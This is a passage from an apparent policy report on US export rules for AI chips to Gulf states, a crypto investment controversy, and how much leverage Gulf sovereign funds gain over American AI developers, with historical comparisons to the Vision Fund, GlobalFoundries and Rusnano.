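G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025)). G42 runs its chips under what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls that it designed and Commerce approved (Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*). After a US-UAE meeting in March 2026, the State Department said the UAE would continue to get American chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

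### The rules in force in late 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from the missile group to the group of countries with the most favourable treatment. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in that group outside the international export control agreements, and that the group does not include Israel or Saudi Arabia. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the official reasons: the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help during the Iran war, its investments and its own controls on sensitive trade.

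BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted recipients that it has approved, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Some newspapers wrongly described the rule as making the chips licence-free for the whole country. The exempt recipients include ten named companies, eight of them American, and UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies. Anthropic is not among the ten, so it would need approval to import chips into the UAE.

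The July rule sets no cap on the number of chips for approved recipients, whereas the November 2025 licences did. To join the list, a company applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, are on the list only temporarily. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and if they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. It argues that export control now depends on who owns the company that holds the chips. If the sale happens, Abu Dhabi would give up control of its main AI company to keep it supplied with chips, a far greater concession than any American AI developer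 is known to have made for Gulf money.

On 19 November 2026, another BIS rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and removed the control-list category for model weights. An American developer that runs a closed model in Abu Dhabi therefore needs no licence specifically for the weights, although general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

The same rule restricts renting computers to Chinese companies. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling access to a computer over the internet was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s.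 Data centres that already provide more than that have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The limit on Chinese customers also applies to G42. The July rule exempts approved recipients from the ordinary licence requirement for chips, but they must still follow restrictions on how they use the chips, including this limit.

| Recipient of advanced AI chips | Does the exporter need a licence? |
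|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and Core42, in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, in the UAE | No |
| MGX, in the UAE | Yes, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Humain, and others in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait | Yes |
| A data centre anywhere that rents Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth | Yes |

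### Investment in exchange for chips

The UAE also agreed to invest in the United States. When the framework was signed in May 2025, the White House announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42 went further that November, promising that everything it built at home would be "matched exactly in the United States", Oneindia reports. When BIS loosened the rules in July 2026, it said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments (BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)).

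At the earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt for construction, matching the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost $220 billion. But the promise is vague, because "finance" could mean a loan or a minority share in a project that other investors mostly pay for.

The general investment pledges are much larger. In March 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon told Trump at the White House that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion and later raised this to almost $1 trillion, and the Qatar Investment Authority plans to invest $500 billion over a decade. The UAE's pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's GDP. MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year, which would cover 7 per cent of that annual amount even if all of it went to the United States.

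No public account compares these pledges with the money that has arrived. In the Federal Register, BIS values the UAE's "foreign direct investment" in the United States at over $1 trillion. That cannot be right in the usual sense of the term, which covers lasting stakes in businesses. In US statistics, Japan is the largest foreign direct investor, with about $800 billion, and the UAE has only tens of billions. The BIS figure may include shares, bonds and property, or money that the UAE has promised but not spent.

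The clearest large transaction in AI infrastructure is the purchase of Aligned Data Centers by MGX, BlackRock and other partners, which valued the company at about $40 billion including debt. Most of the price went to Aligned's previous owners, much as in a secondary share sale, so the further $5 billion that the buyers committed to expanding the company is better evidence of new American capacity. MGX's purchases of new shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also bring money into the country, probably several billion dollars in all.

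It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the chip agreements. MGX was already buying shares in American AI companies in 2024, before any matching promise. An investment it would have made anyway costs Abu Dhabi nothing extra and brings no new capital to the United States, even if both governments count it towards the pledge.

### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Trump's family owns the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial with other investors, including the family of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in it, according to Weiss (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later from company documents. It reported that the money bought 49 per cent of World Liberty and that Trump's son Eric had signed the agreement. The buyers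 paid half the price upfront, and $187 million of that went to entities the Trump family controls, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*.

*White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reports that World Liberty's spokesman confirmed that the deal existed. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the company, adds that World Liberty named two investment vehicles with UAE owners in a court filing in August 2026.

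A second transaction was public from the start. In May 2025 MGX announced that it would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a digital token that World Liberty created and that is meant to stay worth one dollar. The backers of such a token hold dollars or government bonds in reserve and keep the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion in reserves earns $80 million a year for as long as the tokens remain in use, although World Liberty may have to share that income with the firm that manages them.

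Both transactions came before the US–UAE chip agreement, which later benefited Sheikh Tahnoon's company G42, among others. Democratic politicians accuse Trump of selling policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the World Liberty stake "corruption, plain and simple", and House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), a partisan staff report, alleges "digital pay-to-play schemes". When BIS promised in July 2026 to look favourably on MGX's applications, Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about it (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

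Everyone accused has denied the allegations. World Liberty's spokesman said that Trump and Witkoff had no part in the sale and called any claim of a link to the chip decisions "100% false". Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it", and said that his sons handled such matters (Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026)). The White House counsel said that the president takes no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. A White House spokeswoman said that he has no conflict of interest because his assets are in a trust managed by his children.

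No published document shows that anyone promised chips in return for the money, and the order of events cannot prove it. The administration had other reasons to approve the sales, and it licensed the same number of chips for Humain as for G42, although no Saudi stake in World Liberty is known. A Saudi property developer does, however, pay the Trump Organization to use the family's name. But the buyers and the company kept the stake secret for a year, and the Biden administration had been far more reluctant to supply the UAE. Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told Bruggeman and Brennan that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that "we've got no way to know".

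The denial of a conflict of interest is much less convincing than the denial of a bargain. Bruggeman and Brennan point out that blind trusts normally have an independent trustee, and Trump's children are not independent of him. An official has a conflict of interest when his decision could affect his family's business partner, even if the partnership doesn't influence what he decides.

The dispute may soon produce more evidence. WLFireside notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will be able to subpoena records when they take over in January. In early December, four House Democrats asked regulators to consider delaying World Liberty's application for a bank charter, citing its foreign investors among other concerns. *Democrats Call for World Liberty Probe, Seek Delay in Bank Charter Approval* (Terrett, 2026) reports that the company replied that politicians should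 not attack "a compliant financial technology company" but did not address the point about foreign investors.

### Is this a good bargain for the United States?

The administration's main argument for allowing the exports is that they win market share for American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the UAE and G42 critical partners because they can provide gigawatts of power and run AI on American technology, according to a press release published by AAP, *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear security standards encourage other emerging markets to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. That would work best if any country could meet the standards and get the chips, but the UAE's exemption came from a bargain that also involved a war, a defence partnership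 and a $1.4 trillion pledge, which few emerging markets could copy.

Critics object that computing power is leaving the country, and Amodei argued partly on these grounds for keeping large clusters out of the Gulf. How much the United States loses depends on whether it is short of chips or of electricity. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to an American data center. If American sites cannot get enough electricity, the chip might otherwise have sat in a warehouse, and exporting it adds to the computing power that American developers can use. The July rule was supposed to allow exports "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but BIS did not explain how it would measure that.

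Critics worry more that China will get the chips or be able to use them remotely. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Bruggeman and Brennan that China could use the chips at scale for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Supporters answer that trusted, monitored partners are the best protection against this, and G42 has accepted more American monitoring than most foreign companies would. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also blocks the most obvious legal way for China to use the chips.

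These protections depend on enforcement. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and still requires exporters to keep records of what they ship. But under the old system, officials could examine each large sale before it happened, and those who distrusted G42 could object. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration. House Democrats are seeking records of how officials handled a Singapore investigation into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). If BIS struggles to trace chips that smugglers have already moved, giving up the chance to stop a shipment in advance weakens enforcement, even when the buyer is a partner.

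## How much influence do the investors gain over the companies?

An investor can influence a company through formal control or informal leverage. Formal control means rights a court would enforce, such as votes, board seats, vetoes and access to unpublished information. Informal leverage comes from something the company wants and could lose, such as money in the next funding round, space in the investor's data centre or a large government contract. CFIUS looks mainly at formal rights. Amodei was referring to informal leverage when he warned his staff about "soft power".

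Until October 2026, outsiders did not know most of the formal rights that investors had in the leading AI developers. Anthropic then had to publish its rules before selling shares to the public, and those rules give a Gulf fund almost no control over the company.

### What can a shareholder of Anthropic do?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, which differ in their voting rights and in whether they carry a claim on the company's profits.

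| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
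| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share wins every general vote by itself. Game theorists measure a voter's power with the Banzhaf index, which counts the situations in which that voter could change the result. When one voter has 50.1 per cent, nobody else can change the result, so a shareholder with 1 per cent of the votes and one with 30 per cent both score zero. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out the filing's warning that Class A holders usually cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

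MGX probably holds Class A shares, since Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as mainly business partners. Its gain of about $20 billion at $97.17 a share implies at least 206 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, so about 13.3 billion shares exist. Without the non-voting ones, roughly 8.6 billion are left. MGX would then have at least 2.4 per cent of the Class A shares:

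206 million ÷ 8.6 billion × 49.9% = 1.2% of the general vote

Those votes could matter in one case, when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. Their share of the vote is then split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so the Class A holders decide the result. Even then, MGX would be a minor voter. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, a little more than MGX's minimum.

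The general vote also elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust has up to five members with no financial interest in the company, among them Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The existing trustees choose new ones for renewable one-year terms. Investors have no say in this, so a fund that wanted a friendly majority on the board would have to persuade the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but a Gulf fund belongs to neither group.

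The founders' share of control would end if fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Class A holders would then choose three directors on their own, and a large shareholder's votes would count for more. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect the majority.

A sovereign fund keeps the ordinary rights of any shareholder, such as selling its shares, proposing resolutions and asking questions at meetings. Under Delaware law, a class of shares gets its own vote on charter changes that would specifically harm it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose, and anyone with $2 million of its listed shares can sue to enforce that duty. MGX easily meets the threshold. Such a case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested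 decision.

Investors often have more rights before a company lists than after. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the contracts that Anthropic filed. Such agreements normally entitle large private investors to regular financial information until the company lists. MGX may therefore have known more about Anthropic's finances as a shareholder before the listing than it will afterwards.

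### Suppliers have more leverage than Gulf shareholders

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic's stock. They have no general voting rights, but both have far more leverage over the company than MGX does. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those companies also supply its computers. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, and Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the targets. The chip maker Broadcom charges 9 per cent interest on the notes it accepts in place of rent, and 13 per cent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

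These rights are enforceable, but they come from contracts, so a table of shareholders does not show them. As Zinner notes, the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The same caution applies to Gulf governments. None of the financing agreements that Rijo lists is with a Gulf fund, and Anthropic has no known data centre in the region. Its filings give much better evidence of dependence on American technology companies than on Abu Dhabi.

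### What is known about OpenAI and xAI?

OpenAI's shares are not publicly listed, so its agreements with investors remain private, but its basic structure is public. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that develops ChatGPT. Microsoft, which owned about 27 per cent after the reorganisation, cannot outvote the foundation. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on the board.

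One OpenAI director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, has a business connection to MGX. He joined the board in January 2025 and runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a BlackRock company that helped MGX set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership. He does not represent MGX, and directors of large companies often have such connections. But he would have a conflict of interest if the board had to decide whether to accept MGX's terms.

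xAI belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk has long held most of the votes through shares that carry extra ones. Before the two companies merged, filings with the US communications regulator gave him about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes on 42 per cent of its shares. Humain, with about a quarter of 1 per cent of the merged company, cannot outvote him.

Information rights are harder to rule out at Musk's companies. When he bought Twitter in 2022, investors who contributed at least $250 million got special access to confidential company information, according to The Washington Post. Qatar's fund put in $375 million, and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company kept shares worth about $1.9 billion. Twitter, by then called X, merged with xAI in March 2025. It is not publicly known whether any of these rights survived the merger.

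Formal control can also fail when it is most needed. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft had no board seat or vote, but it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models on its computers, and offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The staff's threat probably mattered as much as Microsoft's money, but Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable.

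### How does an investor without votes get leverage?

Suppose a government asks a company for something that would cost the company an amount *c*. If the company refuses, there is a probability *p* that the government's fund stays out of the next round, and replacing its money would cost the company *V*. A company that thinks only about money agrees when:

*c* < *p* × *V*

*V* is usually much smaller than the investment itself, because the company can raise money from other investors. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, which means selling 1.57 per cent of the company. If losing a major investor forced it to lower the price by 10 per cent, it would have to sell 1.75 per cent. The difference is worth about $2.2 billion. If refusing a request has a one in four chance of driving the investor away, OpenAI would agree to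 any request that costs it less than about $550 million.

A government that invests in an AI company might want an early version of a model, an office in its capital or the chief executive's silence about a political prisoner. Agreeing to many such requests would harm the company less than losing the investment. The government doesn't need to make a threat, because the company can make that comparison itself. The company might even do things the government never asked for, which leaves no request for outsiders to find.

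*V* falls when other investors are eager to buy. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that co-led Anthropic's May 2026 round with five others, names MGX as one of 18 "significant investors" behind the co-leads. Anthropic could have replaced MGX within days. The company then kept about $117 billion from its November listing and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. That would cover about 20 months of its obligations at the coming year's rate. The soft power that Amodei described in 2025 is now much weaker at his own company, at least while its shares are popular.

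A data centre gives the host a different kind of leverage, which economists call hold-up. One side makes an investment that is useful only within the relationship, and the other side can then demand better terms. At Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi's companies have spent most of the money so far, so OpenAI has the stronger position at first. It could threaten to leave when its contract ends, and G42 would then have to find another tenant that the US authorities accept. OpenAI's position weakens as it signs up customers who need their data to stay in the country, because it can't serve them from data centres elsewhere. G42 could then charge more at renewal or delay the next buildings.

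The size of the site limits what a host can demand. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal roughly a tenth of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which was about 1.9 gigawatts, and a smaller share of what it has now. Losing them would hurt OpenAI's business in the region but would not stop its research. OpenAI would find a full gigawatt harder to give up.

Government contracts work in a similar way. A government would have to pay OpenAI about $360 million a year to account for 1 per cent of its expected 2026 revenue. No Gulf contract with a published value comes near that.

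### OpenAI's autumn 2026 funding round

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was asking Abu Dhabi for money, preparing to use its data centre and selling services to its government. This period is the best available test of whether Abu Dhabi has informal leverage over the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI plans to raise up to $30bn, at a valuation of up to $1.5tn |
| 5 October | Bloomberg reports talks with UAE funds, including MGX, about as much as $10bn |
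| By 6 November | OpenAI has cut its target to at most $20bn and its valuation to $1.25tn |
| 2 November | OpenAI signs four agreements in Abu Dhabi |
| 6 November | About $11bn has reached OpenAI's account |
| 2 December | The rest of the round is still open |

OpenAI presented its valuation of $1.4 trillion as fixed and had no lead investor to negotiate it, according to Stanciuc. It had also postponed its stock market listing to 2027 at the earliest, so it could not raise money from public investors, whose funding later meant that Anthropic did not need Gulf money. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that AI shares then fell sharply and OpenAI had to scale back its plans.

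The UAE's importance grew as the funding target fell. By 6 November, journalists expected the UAE group to be the largest investor, with a commitment of several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of only hundreds of millions (TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*). Had the group provided the full $10 billion, that would have been a third of the original target but half of the reduced one.

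OpenAI could manage financially without the $10 billion, which would cover less than 4 per cent of the shortfall the company expects by 2030. The signal matters more, because when a company sets its own price and has no lead investor, others watch whether a large, well-informed buyer accepts that price. If MGX had withdrawn in late October, smaller investors might have wondered what it knew.

Altman met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, four days before the first money arrived, and the two sides signed four agreements. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency in Gulf News, describes the agreements.

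- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, running on computers inside the UAE. G42's subsidiary Inception42 is also a party.
- Mubadala will use them to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks, again with Inception42.
- The Abu Dhabi government is turning some of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials to check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot on food imports is already running, and officials make the final decisions.
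- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

The investing and buying organisations overlap heavily. Mubadala, one of the customers, co-founded MGX, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and Inception42's parent company, is the crown prince's uncle. OpenAI was therefore negotiating an investment and several sales with companies that answer to one family. Anyone discussing the investment with OpenAI could easily have raised the sales, and vice versa.

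The timing does not show that either the investment or the agreements depended on the other. Agreements with four organisations take months to prepare, and governments like to sign them when a chief executive visits. OpenAI had been working with the UAE on data centres and AI services since May 2025, long before this round. It has also made agreements about public services or schools with Estonia, Greece and Britain, though no state fund from Estonia or Greece is a known investor. OpenAI clearly wants such customers whether or not they buy its shares.

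OpenAI's Abu Dhabi agreements are weak evidence of leverage. An investor has used leverage when a company does something it would otherwise have refused, and OpenAI had no evident reason to refuse these agreements, which gave it a large oil company and a government as customers. OpenAI may even have put pressure on Abu Dhabi, with its sales team using the funding talks to reach the ministries. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) doesn't give the agreements' prices, which would help to settle the matter. An unusually low price would suggest that OpenAI gave a discount in return for the investment, while an unusually high one would suggest that Abu Dhabi was supporting OpenAI through its government budget as well as its investment funds.

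The Mubadala agreement could give OpenAI some leverage of its own. Mubadala, a state investor whose partner owns shares in OpenAI, will use OpenAI's models to help judge what to buy, possibly including OpenAI's competitors. Unless the contract keeps Mubadala's data away from OpenAI's staff, OpenAI could learn something about Mubadala's plans.

Even the list of early investors is in dispute. Emarat Al Youm's *«أوبن.إيه.آي» تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ 11 مليار دولار* (2026), which comes from the state news agency, names SoftBank and the UAE group MGX as participants in the first $11 billion. According to 杨, Bloomberg names Coatue and T. Rowe Price in that part and lists MGX only in the round as a whole. If Bloomberg is right, the Emirati money may have arrived weeks after the agreements, or may still be on its way. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI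 had extended the round and had not closed it by 2 December. An investor that has promised money has more leverage before sending it, because it can still change its mind.

### Saudi money in SoftBank's Vision Fund

Older investments are easier to judge because their results are known. The largest is the Vision Fund, which the Japanese company SoftBank set up in 2017 to buy shares in technology start-ups. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund committed $45 billion of the Vision Fund's nearly $100 billion, and Mubadala committed $15 billion.

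The terms were generous to the outside investors. About 62 per cent of their money earned a fixed 7 per cent a year, like a loan, and the rest earned a share of the profits. The fixed payments to the Saudi fund came to almost $2 billion a year once SoftBank had drawn the fund's full commitment. The Saudi and Emirati funds also reportedly had a veto over investments above $3 billion. SoftBank chose the companies, so a start-up that took the money dealt with SoftBank and had no Saudi representative on its board.

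On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the government, in their country's consulate in Istanbul. Days later, Bloomberg published an interview in which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised another $45 billion for a second Vision Fund. US intelligence has since concluded that the crown prince approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. He denies approving it.

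SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, cancelled a speech at a Saudi investment conference but still met the crown prince in Riyadh. In November he condemned the killing but said SoftBank had a responsibility to the Saudi people and could not abandon them. SoftBank kept the $45 billion and went on investing it, and the large start-ups it had funded kept their money too. The second $45 billion never came, and SoftBank financed the next fund almost entirely by itself. The killing was only one reason. The office-rental company WeWork, one of SoftBank's biggest investments, nearly collapsed in 2019, which frightened other investors as well.

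The clearest known case of the Gulf funds using their influence was commercial. In late 2018 SoftBank wanted to spend about $16 billion on a majority stake in WeWork, but the Saudi and Emirati funds objected, according to press reports, and SoftBank invested $2 billion instead. No published evidence shows that the funds used their position to change what a start-up built or said.

Uber's experience is more worrying. The Public Investment Fund bought $3.5 billion of its shares directly in 2016, and the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. In a November 2019 Axios interview, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called Khashoggi's killing a "mistake" and compared it to Uber's own fatal accident with a self-driving car. He withdrew the remark within a day and called the murder reprehensible. Nobody has shown that the fund asked him to say it, but it is hard to imagine him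 making the comparison about a government that did not own part of his company.

### Abu Dhabi's ownership of GlobalFoundries

By 2012 Abu Dhabi had complete ownership and control of GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer. The company was created in 2009, when the US chip designer AMD, which was short of money, spun off its factories. Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC) paid AMD $700 million, put $1.4 billion into the new business and promised at least $3.6 billion more. (The vehicle that bought Anthropic shares from FTX also has the initials ATIC in its name.) Mubadala later took over ATIC, and by most estimates Abu Dhabi's total investment passed $20 billion.

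Abu Dhabi wanted a chip industry at home, and ATIC announced plans for a factory near the city's airport but then shelved them. GlobalFoundries expanded in New York State instead, where it received more than $1 billion in public subsidies, and it ran other large plants in Germany and Singapore. Even an owner with every vote could not easily move production to a place without enough experienced engineers and suppliers. In 2018 the company stopped developing the most advanced chips because of the cost. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $26 billion, and Mubadala kept nearly 90 per cent of the shares.

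The US government accepted Abu Dhabi's ownership of GlobalFoundries. It allowed the company to take over IBM's chip factories in 2015, including plants that made parts for the American military, and in 2024 it awarded the company up to $1.5 billion in subsidies. No public record shows that Abu Dhabi used its ownership to obtain military secrets or withhold chips.

AMD had more trouble with GlobalFoundries than the Pentagon did. Its contract required it to buy most of its processors from the factories it had sold. In 2012 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $425 million and give up its last shares in the company so that it could have some chips made elsewhere. This was an ordinary commercial dispute, and a private owner might well have charged the same. But it shows that a company that lets a state-backed partner pay for its equipment may later have to pay to use another supplier. An AI developer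 that rents a whole data centre under a long contract takes a similar risk.

### Rusnano and American biotechnology

The Russian government was more direct. Rusnano, a state company founded in 2007 to create a nanotechnology industry, bought shares in foreign companies on condition that they did some of their work in Russia. In 2011 it invested $25 million each in BIND Biosciences and Selecta Biosciences, two Massachusetts companies that were developing drugs from tiny engineered particles. This was more than half of the little over $47 million that each company raised in the funding round. Both agreed to open Russian subsidiaries for research and development.

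In 2012 Rusnano announced a partnership with Domain Associates, an American venture capital firm. They planned to invest up to $760 million in about 20 US healthcare companies and to make some of the resulting products in Russia.

Both companies met the condition by opening laboratories in Russia, but this did not produce the industry that Rusnano wanted. BIND went bankrupt in 2016, and Pfizer bought most of its assets for about $40 million. Selecta listed in New York and remained an American company. Rusnano ran out of money to repay its debts in 2021. In 2014, an FBI official in Boston warned that investment by another state-backed Russian body, the Skolkovo Foundation, could be a way to obtain sensitive American research.

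BIND and Selecta accepted Rusnano's conditions because both companies were small and would have had trouble replacing its money. Large AI developers have many more investors to choose from. Start-ups that take money from Humain's planned fund, which requires them to run their computing or hire staff in Saudi Arabia, will be much closer to BIND's position than OpenAI is.

### What do studies of sovereign wealth funds find?

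Three cases may be unusual, but economists have also compared hundreds of purchases by state funds. The most relevant study, *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), matched about a thousand sovereign fund purchases of shares in listed companies with similar purchases by private investors. When sovereign funds bought in, the companies' share prices rose, but by less than after private purchases. Over the next three years, the companies' profitability and sales growth declined.

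Bortolotti and colleagues found a larger discount where the fund took a seat on the board, and where a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. They conclude that political influence reduces a company's value. This is plausible, but a fund may also get a board seat because the company was already in trouble and had to accept the fund's terms.

Researchers disagree about how active sovereign funds are. In *Friends or Foes?* (2011), Kotter and Lel found that the funds tend to invest in large companies in financial difficulty and then behave much like passive institutional investors, with little long-term effect on performance or governance. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) found signs of monitoring or influence, such as changes of directors or business deals with the fund's other companies, at slightly more than half of the companies they studied. By that definition, the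 agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi would count as a sign of influence, although OpenAI may have wanted them anyway.

Political motives are clearer in what the funds buy. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) studied 2,662 investments by 29 funds. Funds with politicians in their management invested more at home and bought into industries where prices were high and then fell. Funds that used outside managers did the reverse. MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, belongs to the first group, though its early purchases of Anthropic shares have so far done extremely well.

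Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) found that sovereign funds prefer to invest in countries with which their governments have weaker political ties. One explanation is that governments invest to improve those ties. This explanation does not fit the Gulf's AI investments particularly well, because the United States was already the Gulf states' main security partner.

These studies report averages, and their samples combine the Gulf funds with those of Norway and Singapore. The samples consist mostly of listed companies, many of them banks, and end before any fund had bought into an AI developer. If the findings of Bortolotti and colleagues carry over to AI developers, the Gulf funds' strict government control predicts trouble, but the funds lack the board seats that also predict it. The studies also measure share prices and profits, which might not fall if an AI developer became reluctant to criticise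 a government or to refuse it a product.

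## What do the governments gain, and does it strengthen their rule?

Gulf governments say they are investing in AI mainly to replace income from oil, and they do not list influence over American companies among their reasons. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the UAE regards AI as a chance to diversify its economy in line with its climate pledges. In its AI Strategy 2031, the UAE government estimated that AI could add up to 335 billion dirhams ($91 billion) to the economy. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy set targets for 2030 that include $20 billion of investment and 20,000 trained specialists. Qatar started later, and its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. Qai plans to invest $20 billion with the Canadian firm Brookfield.

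Gulf executives also hope to sell AI abroad. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said the Abu Dhabi campus could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes notes that G42 has named no overseas customers and that the government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI.

Renting out computers would replace only part of the oil money. At the earlier construction cost of $44 billion per gigawatt and a return of 9 per cent, tenants would pay about $9.4 billion a year for each gigawatt. Of that, $6.9 billion would cover wear on the chips and buildings, leaving a profit of $2.5 billion. The 5-gigawatt campus would make about $12 billion a year, before interest on bank loans. The state in the earlier example, which exports 3 million barrels of oil a day, clears $66 billion a year.

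The partnerships bring other benefits that a government cannot easily buy, such as chip export licences and engineers who know how to run very large clusters. They also bring the Gulf states closer to Washington. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia signed an AI agreement and a defence agreement with the United States on the same day. A government that hosts billions of dollars' worth of American companies' computers may hope the United States will be quicker to defend it.

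The UAE wants cheaper and faster public services at home. EconoTimes reports that in April 2026 the government gave itself two years to bring agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, into half of its sectors, services and operations.

A democracy could share all of these aims. Critics worry that the same deals could also help unelected rulers stay in power by giving them money, better surveillance or a better reputation.

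### Could AI profits free rulers from their taxpayers?

Political scientists have asked a similar question about oil for decades. A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, and many historians think representative government in England and France grew out of such bargaining. A government funded by oil can leave its citizens almost untaxed. Scholars call it a rentier state because it collects rent from a resource, much as a landlord does from a building.

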